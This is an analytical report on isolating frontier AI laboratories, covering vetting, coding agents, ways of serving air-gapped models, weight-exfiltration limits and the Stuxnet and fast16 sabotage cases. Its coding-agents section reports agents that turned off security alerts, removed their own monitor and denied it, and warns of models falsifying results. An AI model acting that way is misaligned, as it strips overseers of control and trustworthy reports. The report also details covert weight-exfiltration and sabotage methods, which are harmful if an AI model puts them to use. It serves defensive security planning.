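A private company could set its own rules and vet foreign nationals too. US law generally forbids employers to reject permanent residents or refugees because of their citizenship, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. *Security Architecture Overview*, the part of the SL5 draft that summarizes the design, calls its vetting system the strongest feasible approximation of government clearances in the private sector. A laboratory could turn to classified contracts for stronger vetting, but those contracts could bring the citizenship requirement with them.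 The laboratory might then have to choose between better vetting and keeping many of its best researchers.

Vetting also takes time. In 2024, a contractor's first Top Secret clearance took around eight months, excluding the slowest tenth of cases, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most of the US government's background checks. Many AI researchers have close relatives abroad, which tends to lengthen the investigation. If a laboratory hired 300 people a year and each waited eight months, it would lose 200 person-years of work on its most sensitive projects, although the new staff could do other work in the meantime.

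A company's own checks could be faster than government clearances because they draw on fewer records. The SL5 draft aims to let a laboratory switch to full isolation within six months of deciding to. If the company's checks took as long as government clearances, the laboratory would have to start vetting its existing staff well before that decision to meet that aim.

Some of those staff would leave. Frontier AI researchers can easily find another job, and a competitor without an air gap could offer them similar work while letting them keep their phones at their desks and work from home. The SL5 draft imposes restrictions on the most trusted employees after they leave, but a company has limited power to stop them from joining a rival. California, where many of the laboratories are based, doesn't enforce most agreements against working for a competitor.

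Attrition also weakens security, because people who leave still know the laboratory's methods. If strict rules drove out a tenth of the research staff in a year, the laboratory might protect its weights better but leak more of its methods.

### Evidence from other closed workplaces

Intelligence agencies have tried moving some work out of secure buildings. RAND's *Moving to the Unclassified* studied their options by looking at government organizations that let staff do this. The reported benefits included easier access to outside experts, the ability to keep working when the main building was unavailable, and better recruitment and retention. An AI laboratory that moved its staff into secure rooms would risk losing these benefits.

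This evidence helps identify the drawbacks of isolation but not estimate their size. The organizations reported what they had gained, but they didn't measure how much an analyst produces in each setting. Intelligence agencies could also have analysts study public newspapers in an ordinary office and use the secure one only for classified sources. An isolated laboratory mostly couldn't divide work this way, because most of a frontier researcher's work is secret.

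The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, reviewed how the military buys and develops software in *Software Is Never Done* (2019). It treated the speed of the development cycle as the most important thing to measure. When programmers can release a change quickly, users find its faults quickly, and the programmers fix them before building further. A slow cycle therefore wastes work as well as time, because people keep working from assumptions that turn out to be wrong.

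That reasoning applies well to AI research, where the result of one experiment often determines the next. The military's actual delays are a poor guide, though, because many come from budgeting rules, long contracts and separate testing organizations, which an AI company would not need to copy. An isolated laboratory with its own programmers and computers on the same network could do most of its development inside the boundary without waiting for transfers.

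The example of Los Alamos during the Second World War is more encouraging about whether researchers would relocate. Starting in 1943, the US government persuaded many of the world's leading physicists to move to a guarded site in New Mexico, where censors read their mail. Many were immigrants, including Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division. General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, wanted scientists to know only what their own tasks required, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, held a weekly meeting where they could discuss the whole project.

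Los Alamos helped to produce a bomb in little more than two years, so extreme isolation doesn't always ruin research. But the scientists believed they were racing Nazi Germany, and no rival laboratory was offering them more money. Vetting also failed to stop Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, from giving the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

### Adler's objection and the reply

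Steven Adler objected to air-gapping in a *Fortune* interview that Clubic dates to October 2026, the month OpenAI announced its offline training. According to InfoCom, he argued that research teams would practically have to live at the data centers, and he questioned whether the security gain would justify the burden for a company that air-gapped its training on its own.

*Security Architecture Overview* proposes secure remote offices connected to the data center by encrypted links. Distance isn't much of a technical obstacle. San Francisco is about 2,500 kilometers from central Iowa, and light in a fiber covers the round trip in about 25 milliseconds. Even if the cable took a longer route, a researcher typing commands would barely notice the delay.

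As the reply suggests, a researcher could keep her home in San Francisco, but she would have to go to a secure building to access the network. Even a dozen colleagues in London or Zurich would need their own secure building, with the same guards, shielded rooms and two-person rule. The laboratory might find it cheaper to close small offices and ask those researchers to move to a large one.

The link also weakens the air gap if it runs over shared equipment. To avoid this, a laboratory would need either private fiber all the way or a single site. Adler would then be largely right, though the site would not have to be in Iowa. It could be anywhere with enough electricity and a city where researchers would be willing to live.

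The second part of his objection is harder to answer with better engineering. If only one company isolates its research, it alone works more slowly and loses staff because of it. A state that fails to steal its model might steal a similar one from a less careful rival, so the public would benefit much less from the isolation, even if the company kept its own secrets. If every frontier laboratory had to meet the same standard, none would fall behind the others because of isolation, and researchers who disliked the rules would have fewer places to go.

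### Coding agents inside the boundary

AI models now do much of the programming at frontier laboratories, which makes isolation more complicated than it was a few years ago. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude writes over 80 percent of the company's internal code. OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. These are the companies' own figures, and lines of code are a crude measure of work, but a laboratory that cut its researchers off from these models would lose a great deal.

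An isolated laboratory would have to run its coding agents (models that write, run and correct programs with little supervision) inside its own network. It would need enough chips to run them for all its researchers, and those chips would use space and power that could otherwise go to training. It would also have to bring in each better model as it became available, unless it had trained that model inside the network.

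The SL5 design creates a further difficulty because the best model's weights must stay in an enclave that releases very little data. If 1,000 researchers each ran ten agents, and each agent wrote 100 tokens a second, the agents would produce nearly 16 gigabytes of text an hour, about 40,000 times RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. If the laboratory widened the connection to carry all this text, a thief who took over the connection could send out a compressed copy of a one-terabyte model in about four hours.

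Most of that text is the agents' reasoning and failed attempts, which nobody outside the enclave needs. If the laboratory released only the finished code, perhaps 1 percent of the total, the same theft would take over two weeks, which might be long enough for someone to notice. The laboratory could also give researchers a weaker model outside the enclave, which fits the SL5 design better. But the researchers would then program with a model less capable than the one they had built, and perhaps less capable than what a competitor's staff use every day.

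Coding agents would also reduce some of the difficulties of isolation. A good model inside the network can explain most error messages, so researchers would make fewer trips to the ordinary computer. It can rewrite a small outside library instead of waiting for somebody to import it. Agents don't need housing near the data center, and they can work at night. If they let 200 people do the work of 1,000, the laboratory would have far fewer people who need vetting or could betray it.

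Human approvals would become a bigger bottleneck if AI agents wrote the code. If a change to the training code takes five hours to write and one hour to review and sign, the review takes up a sixth of the total time. If an agent writes the same change in half an hour, the review takes up two-thirds. A laboratory would then be tempted to let another model review the changes, which would remove the delay but also the human control that the boundary is supposed to provide.

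Clubic describes two incidents in early October in which OpenAI's agents weakened the company's monitoring during ordinary internal programming tasks. An agent running GPT-6.1 Sol turned off alerts to the security team. Another, running GPT-6 Astra, removed its own monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI found that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but had interpreted routine programming instructions as permission to weaken them.

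An air gap would not have prevented either incident, because the agents had been given access to the systems they were working on. On an isolated network, the same kind of mistake could disable a scanner in the staging area or loosen a software-controlled limit on outgoing data. The laboratory would need to keep its agents away from the code that runs the boundary, or have people check every change to it. For the same reason, an agent shouldn't count as the second person in a two-person rule.

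Deliberate sabotage would be harder to catch. Transformer points out that a capable model could falsify a few numbers, hide inconvenient results or steer researchers toward unproductive ideas, none of which requires internet access. The same article warns that a malicious employee could use a well-behaved model to steal its own weights, so a laboratory would have to monitor what people ask its agents to do as well as what they do themselves.

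People must also be able to stop an agent quickly. When an OpenAI model reached a public chatbot in September, staff received an alert in less than 12 minutes and a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later, but the model kept working for almost two and a half hours before someone stopped it, according to Clubic. On an isolated network, staff at home couldn't investigate such an alert or shut the model down, so the night shift would need the skill and authority to do both.

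### What a slowdown would mean over two years

Suppose a laboratory expects to spend 24 months developing its next model, and isolation reduces its monthly progress by 10 or 30 percent. Both percentages are illustrative. The 10 percent case is close to the earlier estimate for a researcher with a good local library. The 30 percent case allows for poor tools, slow approvals and the loss of some experienced staff.

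If isolation slowed research by 10 percent, a laboratory would need 26.7 months to finish a project planned for 24, almost three months late. A 30 percent slowdown would extend the project to 34.3 months, a delay of more than ten. The delay grows faster than the percentage because the laboratory also works at the slower rate during the extra months.

This estimate assumes that isolation slows everything down equally, but a long training run takes the same time behind an air gap because its speed doesn't depend on people looking things up. If only half of the 24 months depended on how fast people worked, the delays would be much shorter.

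| Work affected | 10 percent slower | 30 percent slower |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2.7 months late | 10.3 months late |
| Half of it | 1.3 months late | 5.1 months late |

Even the shortest of these delays is longer than OpenAI's two pauses in 2026, which together lasted about three and a half weeks. The table also leaves out the time needed to build the facilities, vet the existing staff and move them in. A laboratory could avoid interrupting its research by doing this before starting a new model. Switching halfway through would add to the delays above.

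## Serving a model that was trained in isolation

A laboratory that sells access to its model cannot keep that model behind an air gap. When a customer asks a question, chips that hold the weights have to compute the answer and send it back within seconds, but under the strict definition of an air gap, a person would have to carry every answer out by hand.

One data center is rarely enough to serve a frontier model. Each group of chips that answers customers needs its own copy of the weights, and a popular model needs many groups. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that AWS would also offer the model to customers. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*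 reports that the chipmaker Cerebras planned to offer access to an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Deals like these normally put the weights on machines that another company runs.

A laboratory that trains a model in isolation could transfer the finished weights to connected data centers, keep the weights in the isolated facility and let out only text, or sell a smaller model derived from the isolated one.

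### Sending the weights to connected data centers

The simplest arrangement is to train behind the gap and then have couriers carry the finished weights on encrypted disks to ordinary data centers. Ryan Greenblatt suggested something similar in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He wrote that if training and serving are separate phases, the training site could limit outgoing data much more tightly than the sites that serve customers.

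The air gap still protects whatever stays behind it, including the training code, data, experimental results and the next model. It also keeps a model off the internet during training. Moving the weights adds little to the burden of isolation, since a few disks can hold them.

After that, the weights are only as safe as the least secure site that has them, because a thief needs only one copy. If 20 sites each had a one percent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 18 percent.

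Confidential computing could reduce this risk by decrypting the weights only inside the chip, as in the SL5 enclaves. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for serving a model this way. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, proposes running a developer's model in a customer's own building while the developer keeps sole control of the weights. But vendors don't claim that current chips withstand physical attacks, which is a serious weakness when the developer doesn't own the building.

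### Letting out only text

Greenblatt's main proposal keeps the weights in an inner data center. An outer data center deals with customers and passes their questions to the inner one, which sends back answers over a link with a hard limit on how much data it can carry. Data has to travel both ways, so the link can't be a data diode and the inner center isn't air-gapped.

To keep the limit low, the inner center compresses each answer using a weaker model that the laboratory could tolerate losing. Both centers run this model, which predicts each word of the answer in turn. The inner center needs to send almost nothing when the prediction is good and sends a correction when it is poor, so the outer center can rebuild the answer exactly.

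*Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model's weights are about the same size. A commenter on the post estimated one to ten terabytes for both the weights and the daily text output of each data center. Both estimates are guesses based on public data, but they suggest that if the gateway doesn't compress outgoing text, an attacker could send out the weights in about a day.

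Greenblatt thought compression might shrink the text a hundredfold. Rinberg and his colleagues shrank chatbot conversations to 9 percent of their original size, using a weaker model adapted to each topic. On mathematics and programming problems, they reached about 3 percent by first having the strong model rewrite its answers more concisely. But a thief can compress the model's weights too. The table shows how long stealing a one-terabyte model would take using the link's full capacity, first at its original 16 bits per weight and then compressed to one bit, which is probably achievable.

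| Text the gateway lets out each day | Original weights | Compressed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte, uncompressed | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| 90 gigabytes, compressed | 11 days | 17 hours |
| 30 gigabytes, shortened and compressed | 33 days | 2 days |

A thief who used the whole link would cut off every customer, and staff would notice. A more patient thief who controlled the server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, for example by choosing between two words that fit equally well. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to catch this. A model picks each word partly at random, but the computer generates that randomness from a starting number called the seed. A separate server with the same seed can rerun the model and check whether it picks the same words.

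The check can't be perfect because there are small differences between runs. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, it left the thief less than 0.5 percent of the traffic to hide data in. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that this would extend the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. By then the model might no longer be worth having. If the thief first compressed the weights to one bit each, though, the theft would take less than two weeks. The largest model they tested was also far smaller than a frontier model.

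The gateway's main drawback is that every chip serving customers has to be in an inner data center. The lab would need secure buildings for its whole business, not just training, and could not simply rent capacity from AWS or Cerebras. It might also have to stop selling images and video, because a ten-megabyte video clip uses as much of the gateway's limit as about 2.5 million tokens of text.

The limit also doesn't stop every attack. Greenblatt points out that someone who hacked the inner center could run the model there, unmonitored, without taking the weights out. Customers' questions arrive automatically, so an attacker could try to exploit a flaw in the software that processes them.

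Greenblatt, who said he wasn't a security expert, gave his proposal about a 25 percent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break in physically. He saw a 60 percent chance that compressing answers and limiting uploads would at least be a useful line of defense. According to Rinberg, Anthropic has since adopted upload limits to prevent theft of its weights, so at least one company thinks it can use them and still serve customers.

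*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* tested a much narrower gateway between two versions of Anthropic's Claude, the small Haiku and the large Opus. Haiku tried a problem, wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, received Opus's answers and tried again. On problems that only the stronger models had solved, Haiku succeeded on its second try between 7 and 72 percent of the time, depending on the test.

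Most of this improvement came from Haiku asking questions rather than from Opus's answers. Haiku fixed 36 percent of the programming problems when it answered its own questions, compared with 38 percent with Opus's help. On a set of very hard academic questions, the figures were 6.5 and 7.9 percent. Opus also had the correct solutions, which it wouldn't have in real use. On this evidence, a customer would be paying for performance only slightly better than the weaker model's.

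### Selling a smaller model

If customers mostly get a weaker model anyway, the laboratory could release only a weaker model and keep the strong one behind the air gap. The usual method is distillation, in which the strong model answers many questions and a smaller model learns to imitate the answers. The laboratory would do both steps behind the gap, then send only the smaller model's weights to connected data centers.

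A thief who broke into one of those data centers would get the smaller model, but not the strong model or the methods used to train it. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, so laboratories already have a reason to make them. OpenAI describes its mini and nano models as smaller, faster variants of its flagships (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*), but it sells the flagships as well.

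Some researchers expect laboratories to stop serving models to the public once those models can do AI research. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question thought that laboratories would keep such models to themselves, and 20 percent expected public releases. One predicted that a laboratory would sell cheaper distilled versions of its base model but withhold the base model itself, because of its cost and the risk that others would distill it.

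The main cost is lost sales. If a competitor sells its best model, customers who need the most capable system will buy from the competitor. The laboratory can respond by releasing a better distilled model, but then the theft of that model becomes more serious. The arrangement works only while the distilled model is good enough for customers but still far enough behind the original that a thief would gain much less by stealing it. The arrangement also leaves outsiders knowing less about the most capable systems. Charnock and colleagues point out that the use of these systems inside companies already gets little external oversight.

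### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can use distillation too, without breaking into anything. It opens accounts, asks the model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models.

GPT-5.6 Sol's list price was $30 per million output tokens, so ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $300,000, plus a smaller sum for the questions. The answers would total about 40 gigabytes of text. Spread over a few months, that is well under a tenth of a percent of the terabyte a day that Rinberg estimates for OpenAI, so a limit on outgoing data would not block them.

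A copy trained on the model's answers would usually be worse than the original. The competitor needs a capable model of its own to start from, and it learns only from answers to the questions it asks. It doesn't get the weights, and it has to work out how the laboratory trained the model. Still, for a company a year behind, this may be a much better option than attacking a secure data center.

Controls on stored weights don't stop a paying customer from using the model's outputs to train an imitator. RAND names this threat, model extraction, in its list of controls for deployed weights, but the controls listed are measures such as encryption, restricted access and isolated storage. To counter extraction, a laboratory has to look for suspicious accounts, limit each account's queries, and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which would be especially useful for training an imitator. All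 three arrangements are vulnerable to extraction, although with the third a competitor can learn only from the smaller model.

### Training that depends on outside sites

Some kinds of training need the weights to leave the training site repeatedly, not just once when the model is finished. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, explained how it improves the model that suggests code as people type. Several times a day, it releases a new version, records which suggestions users accept, and trains the next version on those records.

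Bringing such records across an air gap is easy. A million conversations of 10,000 tokens each take up about 40 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit diode can carry in about half a minute. Screening them is harder, because anyone can become a customer and write something meant to corrupt the next version. The new weights also have to go back out, since the model learns best from reactions to its latest behavior. Couriers could carry them out every week, but not every two hours. The text gateway suits this kind of training better, because the weights stay inside and only the customers' reactions have to come in.

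Training across several sites creates a similar need even without customers. In reinforcement learning, one site can update the weights while others run the model's attempts at each task. Those other sites need the new weights after each round. Sending a one-terabyte model to four sites every hour requires a link of about nine gigabits a second, and a thief who controlled that link could take the whole model in 15 minutes. Like the exchange of gradients, this traffic would far exceed the limit on a weight enclave.

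### The time before release

If a laboratory sends its finished weights to connected data centers, isolating training protects them only until then. That period can be short. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available to its staff on February 24, 2026, and had still not opened the model to all customers six weeks later, on April 7, the date of the model's *System Card* (2026).

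The records for other models are incomplete. Anthropic used several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during late-stage training, but the passage that Pistillo quotes gives no dates. OpenAI was already moving work on Astra to more secure systems in August 2026 and began releasing the model on September 3. These periods have different starting points, so they don't show whether the time before release is getting shorter. They all exclude earlier months of training, when the weights exist but are less valuable.

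If the weights are still worth stealing a year after release, six weeks of internal use is about 10 percent of the time they need protecting, and six months is a third. The period of internal use can also grow when a laboratory finds a problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that staff had begun to use on a limited basis. OpenAI paused access after the model failed in ways that the company's tests had missed.

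AI labs already guard this period more closely than they used to. OpenAI says that for Astra and similar models it introduced stricter isolation and encrypted the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. It also requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it.

Training methods can stay secret for much longer than weights. A customer sees the model's answers but not how the laboratory filtered its data or designed its reinforcement learning tasks. Even a thief with the weights would have to guess at much of this. The laboratory can reuse the methods in its next model, so they are still worth keeping secret after the current one is on sale. They can still leak through departing staff, and competitors may discover them independently.

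An unreleased model also stays protected until the laboratory chooses to sell it. Today that period is usually weeks or months, but it could become years if laboratories come to earn more from using their best models than from selling them, as the SL5 draft expects.

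## Stuxnet and the sabotage of an isolated plant

Stuxnet is malware built to damage centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. It was circulating by November 2007 and became public in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Researchers recovered the code, so they know in detail what it was designed to do, but they know much less about how it got into the plant and how much harm it did.

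Most of the public account of Stuxnet comes from three early analyses. Symantec, an American security company, analyzed the code in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, worked out what the code would do to the machinery. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a think tank in Washington, looked for signs of damage in nuclear inspectors' reports.

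### A plant that already had trouble

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the lighter form of uranium, which reactors and bombs need, from the heavier one. At Natanz, 164 centrifuges formed a cascade, and 18 cascades made up a module. According to Langner, the design was obsolete and the centrifuges kept breaking, but Iran could build new ones faster than the old ones failed. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off and the rest of the cascade kept running. The plant's operators were therefore used to failures, which made sabotage easier to hide.

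Small industrial computers called controllers ran the valves and motors. Engineers usually program controllers like these from Windows laptops, with Siemens software called Step 7. The laptops are often kept off the internet too, but people carry them around and plug USB sticks into them.

### How the code got in

The oldest known version of Stuxnet spread only by infecting Step 7 project files, according to *Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 Symantec report by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues. When an engineer opened an infected project, it infected their laptop. Langner thinks this version needed either someone with access to the plant or an infected file on a USB stick that such a person used.

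From June 2009, newer versions of Stuxnet spread much more aggressively, through USB sticks, shared folders and flaws in Windows. Each copy recorded the computers it had passed through. Symantec used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. One USB stick had apparently infected three computers at the same organization.

Symantec didn't name the five organizations. Langner argues that the attackers reached Natanz through contractors, who had weaker security than the plant but could carry their laptops past the guards and connect them to its most critical systems. The records are consistent with this, but don't show who took the code inside.

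Journalists have reported a more direct route for the early version. In 2019, Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk wrote that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic. In 2024, the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* instead identified the agent as a Dutch engineer. Both accounts relied heavily on intelligence sources, and it is impossible to tell from the code which is right.

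### Recognizing the target

By late September 2010, Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. It sabotaged equipment only when it found a particular arrangement of machines.

The early version of Stuxnet read the labels that engineers had given their devices. The label "PV-A21-8-160", for example, would mean a valve on centrifuge 160 in cascade 8 of module A21. It also checked that the centrifuges were arranged in 15 stages of the right sizes, which add up to the 164 centrifuges in a Natanz cascade. It then scored the cascades and chose the six that matched best.

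The later version of Stuxnet searched for at least 33 frequency converters, the devices that set a motor's speed, from one Finnish and one Iranian manufacturer. It monitored them for about 13 days to confirm that the motors were running in the expected range.

### First the valves, then the speeds

The early version sabotaged the plant by raising the gas pressure. It waited, perhaps for a month, until the cascades were running steadily. Then it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so that operators would see nothing wrong and the automatic alarms would not go off. Meanwhile, it closed valves through which gas left the cascade. Gas kept flowing in, so the pressure on the spinning rotors rose.

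Each stage also had an exhaust valve to release excess pressure. Langner believes Stuxnet kept these valves shut by changing the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that dangerous pressure registered as normal. The code monitored the centrifuges closely and stopped before it destroyed hundreds at once. He concludes that the attackers wanted the rotors to wear out early, in a way that looked like poor workmanship. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) likewise suggests that the valve attack could damage many centrifuges without making the operator suspicious.

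The later version of Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed instead of tampering with their valves. Their normal speed was about 63,000 revolutions a minute. Stuxnet sped them up to 84,600 for 15 minutes, then let them run normally for about a month. Next it slowed them almost to a stop, over 50 minutes, before returning them to normal speed. A rotor vibrates strongly as it passes through certain speeds, and can break each time.

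In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), Albright, Brannan and Walrond calculated for the Institute for Science and International Security that the top speed Stuxnet commanded was close to the most the centrifuges' aluminum rotors could withstand. The motors probably accelerated too slowly to reach that speed in 15 minutes, but vibration might have broken the rotors anyway.

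Langner found that Stuxnet hid the speed attack by suspending the controller's normal program, so the speed in its memory stopped updating. The centrifuges were supposed to turn at a constant speed, so a frozen number looked right. He notes that staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection. Many accounts mistakenly say that the looped recording hid this attack as well.

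### Discovery

VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, reported the malware in June 2010. According to a popular story, a programming error had let it escape from Natanz when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller. Langner rejects this because the code on the controllers lacked the part needed to infect a computer. He thinks contractors carried the malware to their other clients, and it then spread through private connections between company networks. Symantec also concluded that it spread between organizations that worked together.

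Someone submitted the early version of Stuxnet to a public scanning service in 2007, which made it available to antivirus companies, but they did not recognize it as malware for about six years. Later versions included drivers signed with certificates stolen from two hardware companies, so Windows accepted the drivers as genuine.

This is discouraging for a laboratory that plans to scan incoming files and check their publishers' signatures. A rule that computers run only code signed by the laboratory would have stopped the drivers, unless the laboratory had approved them, but it might not have stopped the infected project files, which an engineer would think of as data. AI researchers face a similar danger, because files in some common formats for saved models can run code when opened.

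### How much damage it did

The best evidence of damage comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited Natanz regularly. Albright and colleagues used its reports to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. In one module, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades by the end of January 2010. *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011) reported that the inspectors' cameras had recorded workers hauling away crates of broken equipment.

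Officials close to the IAEA told ISIS that up to 10 percent of the centrifuges could fail in an ordinary year. Iran had nearly 8,700 installed at the time and apparently lost more than a normal year's worth in a few months. But a bad batch of parts could also explain the losses. Albright and colleagues couldn't confirm that the plant used the frequency converters Stuxnet looked for, and called the malware a reasonable but unproven explanation. Iran's president admitted only to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges.

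Experts disagree even more about the delay to Iran's program. Langner estimated it at two years. A later ISIS report, quoted by Dawn, found that Stuxnet set back the centrifuge program in 2010 but did not delay the buildup of enriched uranium. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and suggested that Iran may even have benefited. Part of the reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, is that the attack made Iran more careful.

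The uranium figures support the skeptics. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, though nobody knows how fast it would have grown without Stuxnet. Iran also had thousands of spare centrifuges, whereas a laboratory that discovered its main training run was corrupt would have no spare run. It might have to go back to an old checkpoint and lose weeks or months.

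### Sabotage that changes the answers

In April 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne described fast16, a program from about 2005 that attacked calculations instead of machinery. Security Boulevard's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* (2026) reports that fast16 put small, systematic errors into the results of engineering and simulation software and spread to other Windows computers through weak passwords on shared folders.

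The Hacker News (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the attackers spread the malware to get "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility". A scientist who repeated a doubtful calculation on a colleague's computer would get the same wrong answer.

A month later, Symantec and another security team, Carbon Black, worked out which calculations Fast16 changed. The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026) explains that the malware looked for simulations of high explosives and acted only if the simulated material was denser than 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Uranium gets that dense only when an implosion compresses it, as in a nuclear weapon. Simulations that stayed below that density would have given correct results.

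Fast16's origin is uncertain. SecurityWeek reports that its name appeared in a leak of US National Security Agency hacking tools, and that SentinelOne found signs of American origin. Schneier (2026) writes in *Fast16 Malware* that a state almost certainly made it, probably the United States, and that it was used against Iran. The Hacker News' first report dates fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet, but Stuxnet's attackers had registered their first control servers by November 2005, so the two projects may have overlapped.

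### One crossing is enough for sabotage

A saboteur only has to get malware into an isolated network, provided that the malware carries all its instructions, whereas a spy also has to get the stolen data out.

In 2011, researchers found malware called Duqu. *W32.Duqu*, by Chien, OMurchu and Falliere, describes it as nearly identical to Stuxnet but built for espionage. Stuxnet could contact outside servers from any infected computer with internet access, and the attackers used this link to monitor its spread and send updates. But Symantec found that everything needed for the sabotage was already in the program, because the target computers were unlikely to have a connection. If a newer version arrived on a USB stick, infected computers could pass it to one another inside the plant.

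Iran cut off the outside servers in August 2010, but controllers that were already infected would have kept running the attack. By then the attackers couldn't have stopped it either.

So neither a strict limit on outgoing data nor an inward data diode would do much to stop sabotage already under way at an AI laboratory.

However, sabotage may require espionage first. Stuxnet's makers knew the layout of the cascades and the exact models of the equipment. Symantec speculated that an insider or an earlier piece of malware had stolen the plans. Langner believes the attackers must also have tested the code on a working copy of a cascade containing real uranium gas. An air gap that keeps a laboratory's designs secret therefore makes sabotage harder to prepare.

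An air gap also makes it harder for attackers to know whether their sabotage worked. Stuxnet's makers could look for signs of damage in the reports of IAEA inspectors. A laboratory has no such inspectors, but if it sells its model, attackers can test the model like any other customer.

### Sabotaging a training run

An attacker could corrupt training much as fast16 corrupted simulations. Suppose the chips' arithmetic library occasionally introduced a small error into the gradients used to adjust the weights. The run would finish, but the model would be slightly worse than it should be. Researchers might blame the data or abandon a good idea because it seemed not to work. Training runs often disappoint for innocent reasons, so the sabotage would be hard to notice, just as Stuxnet's was because centrifuges were already unreliable. Poisoned training data could also do harm without sending anything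 out of the isolated network.

But an attacker would find it harder to prepare for a laboratory's code than for a plant's equipment. The piping and controllers at Natanz stayed largely the same for years, and Langner thinks almost any change in configuration would have made the valve attack fail. Iran did later change the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades. A laboratory's researchers, by contrast, change their training code every day. In the infections Symantec traced, Stuxnet took a median of 26 days just to get from its makers to its first victim. In that time, an attack written for one version of a laboratory's code could easily go out of date.

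Some parts of the system, including the chips, their firmware and the basic arithmetic libraries, change much more slowly than the researchers' own code. Many companies use the same products, so an attacker can buy them and practise an attack on them in private, without copying a secret plant. The cooling equipment in a data center also depends on industrial controllers, which makes it a target much like the one at Natanz. An attacker would probably choose one of these targets over the researchers' code.

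The attacker also has limited time. Stuxnet's first control servers date from 2005, two years before the earliest known copy and almost five before its discovery, whereas a training run usually lasts months. A campaign that took years to prepare would make little sense against one model, but it could still work against a laboratory that kept using the same equipment.

Langner criticizes people who recommend air gaps as the answer to Stuxnet, because authorized contractors can carry malware across them. RAND's ban on connecting outside devices to the isolated network, even for urgent repairs, would close that route. The laboratory would then need its own diagnostic equipment and staff who could repair unfamiliar machines without the manufacturer's laptop.

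To catch errors like those from fast16, a laboratory could repeat a small sample of its training steps on separate computers and compare the results. Those computers would need independently built software, and ideally another manufacturer's chips, or they might produce the same errors. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the laboratory would have to decide how large a mismatch to tolerate. An attacker who knew that threshold could try to keep the errors below it.

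## Espionage tools that carry data out on removable media

Unlike a saboteur, a spy has to get data out of the isolated network. The usual method is to hide the stolen files on a USB drive that an employee already carries between that network and an ordinary computer. The attacker can't choose when the drive moves, who carries it or which computer it goes into next.

The attacker first infects a computer with internet access, often by email. When somebody plugs a drive into that computer, the malware copies itself onto the drive. An employee then takes the drive to the isolated network, where the malware runs, looks for files and hides copies of them on the drive. Once the drive is back in the connected computer, the malware there sends the files to the attacker.

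Stealing data on removable media is slow because every exchange between the attacker and the malware requires someone to carry the drive across. If an employee does this once a week, the first trip might bring back a description of the isolated computer, the second a list of its files, and the third the files the attacker chose. On a connected network, an intruder could do all this in an afternoon. The attacker can save trips by programming the malware in advance to take certain files, such as every Word document, but then can't correct a bad guess.

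### Seventeen tools, all using USB drives

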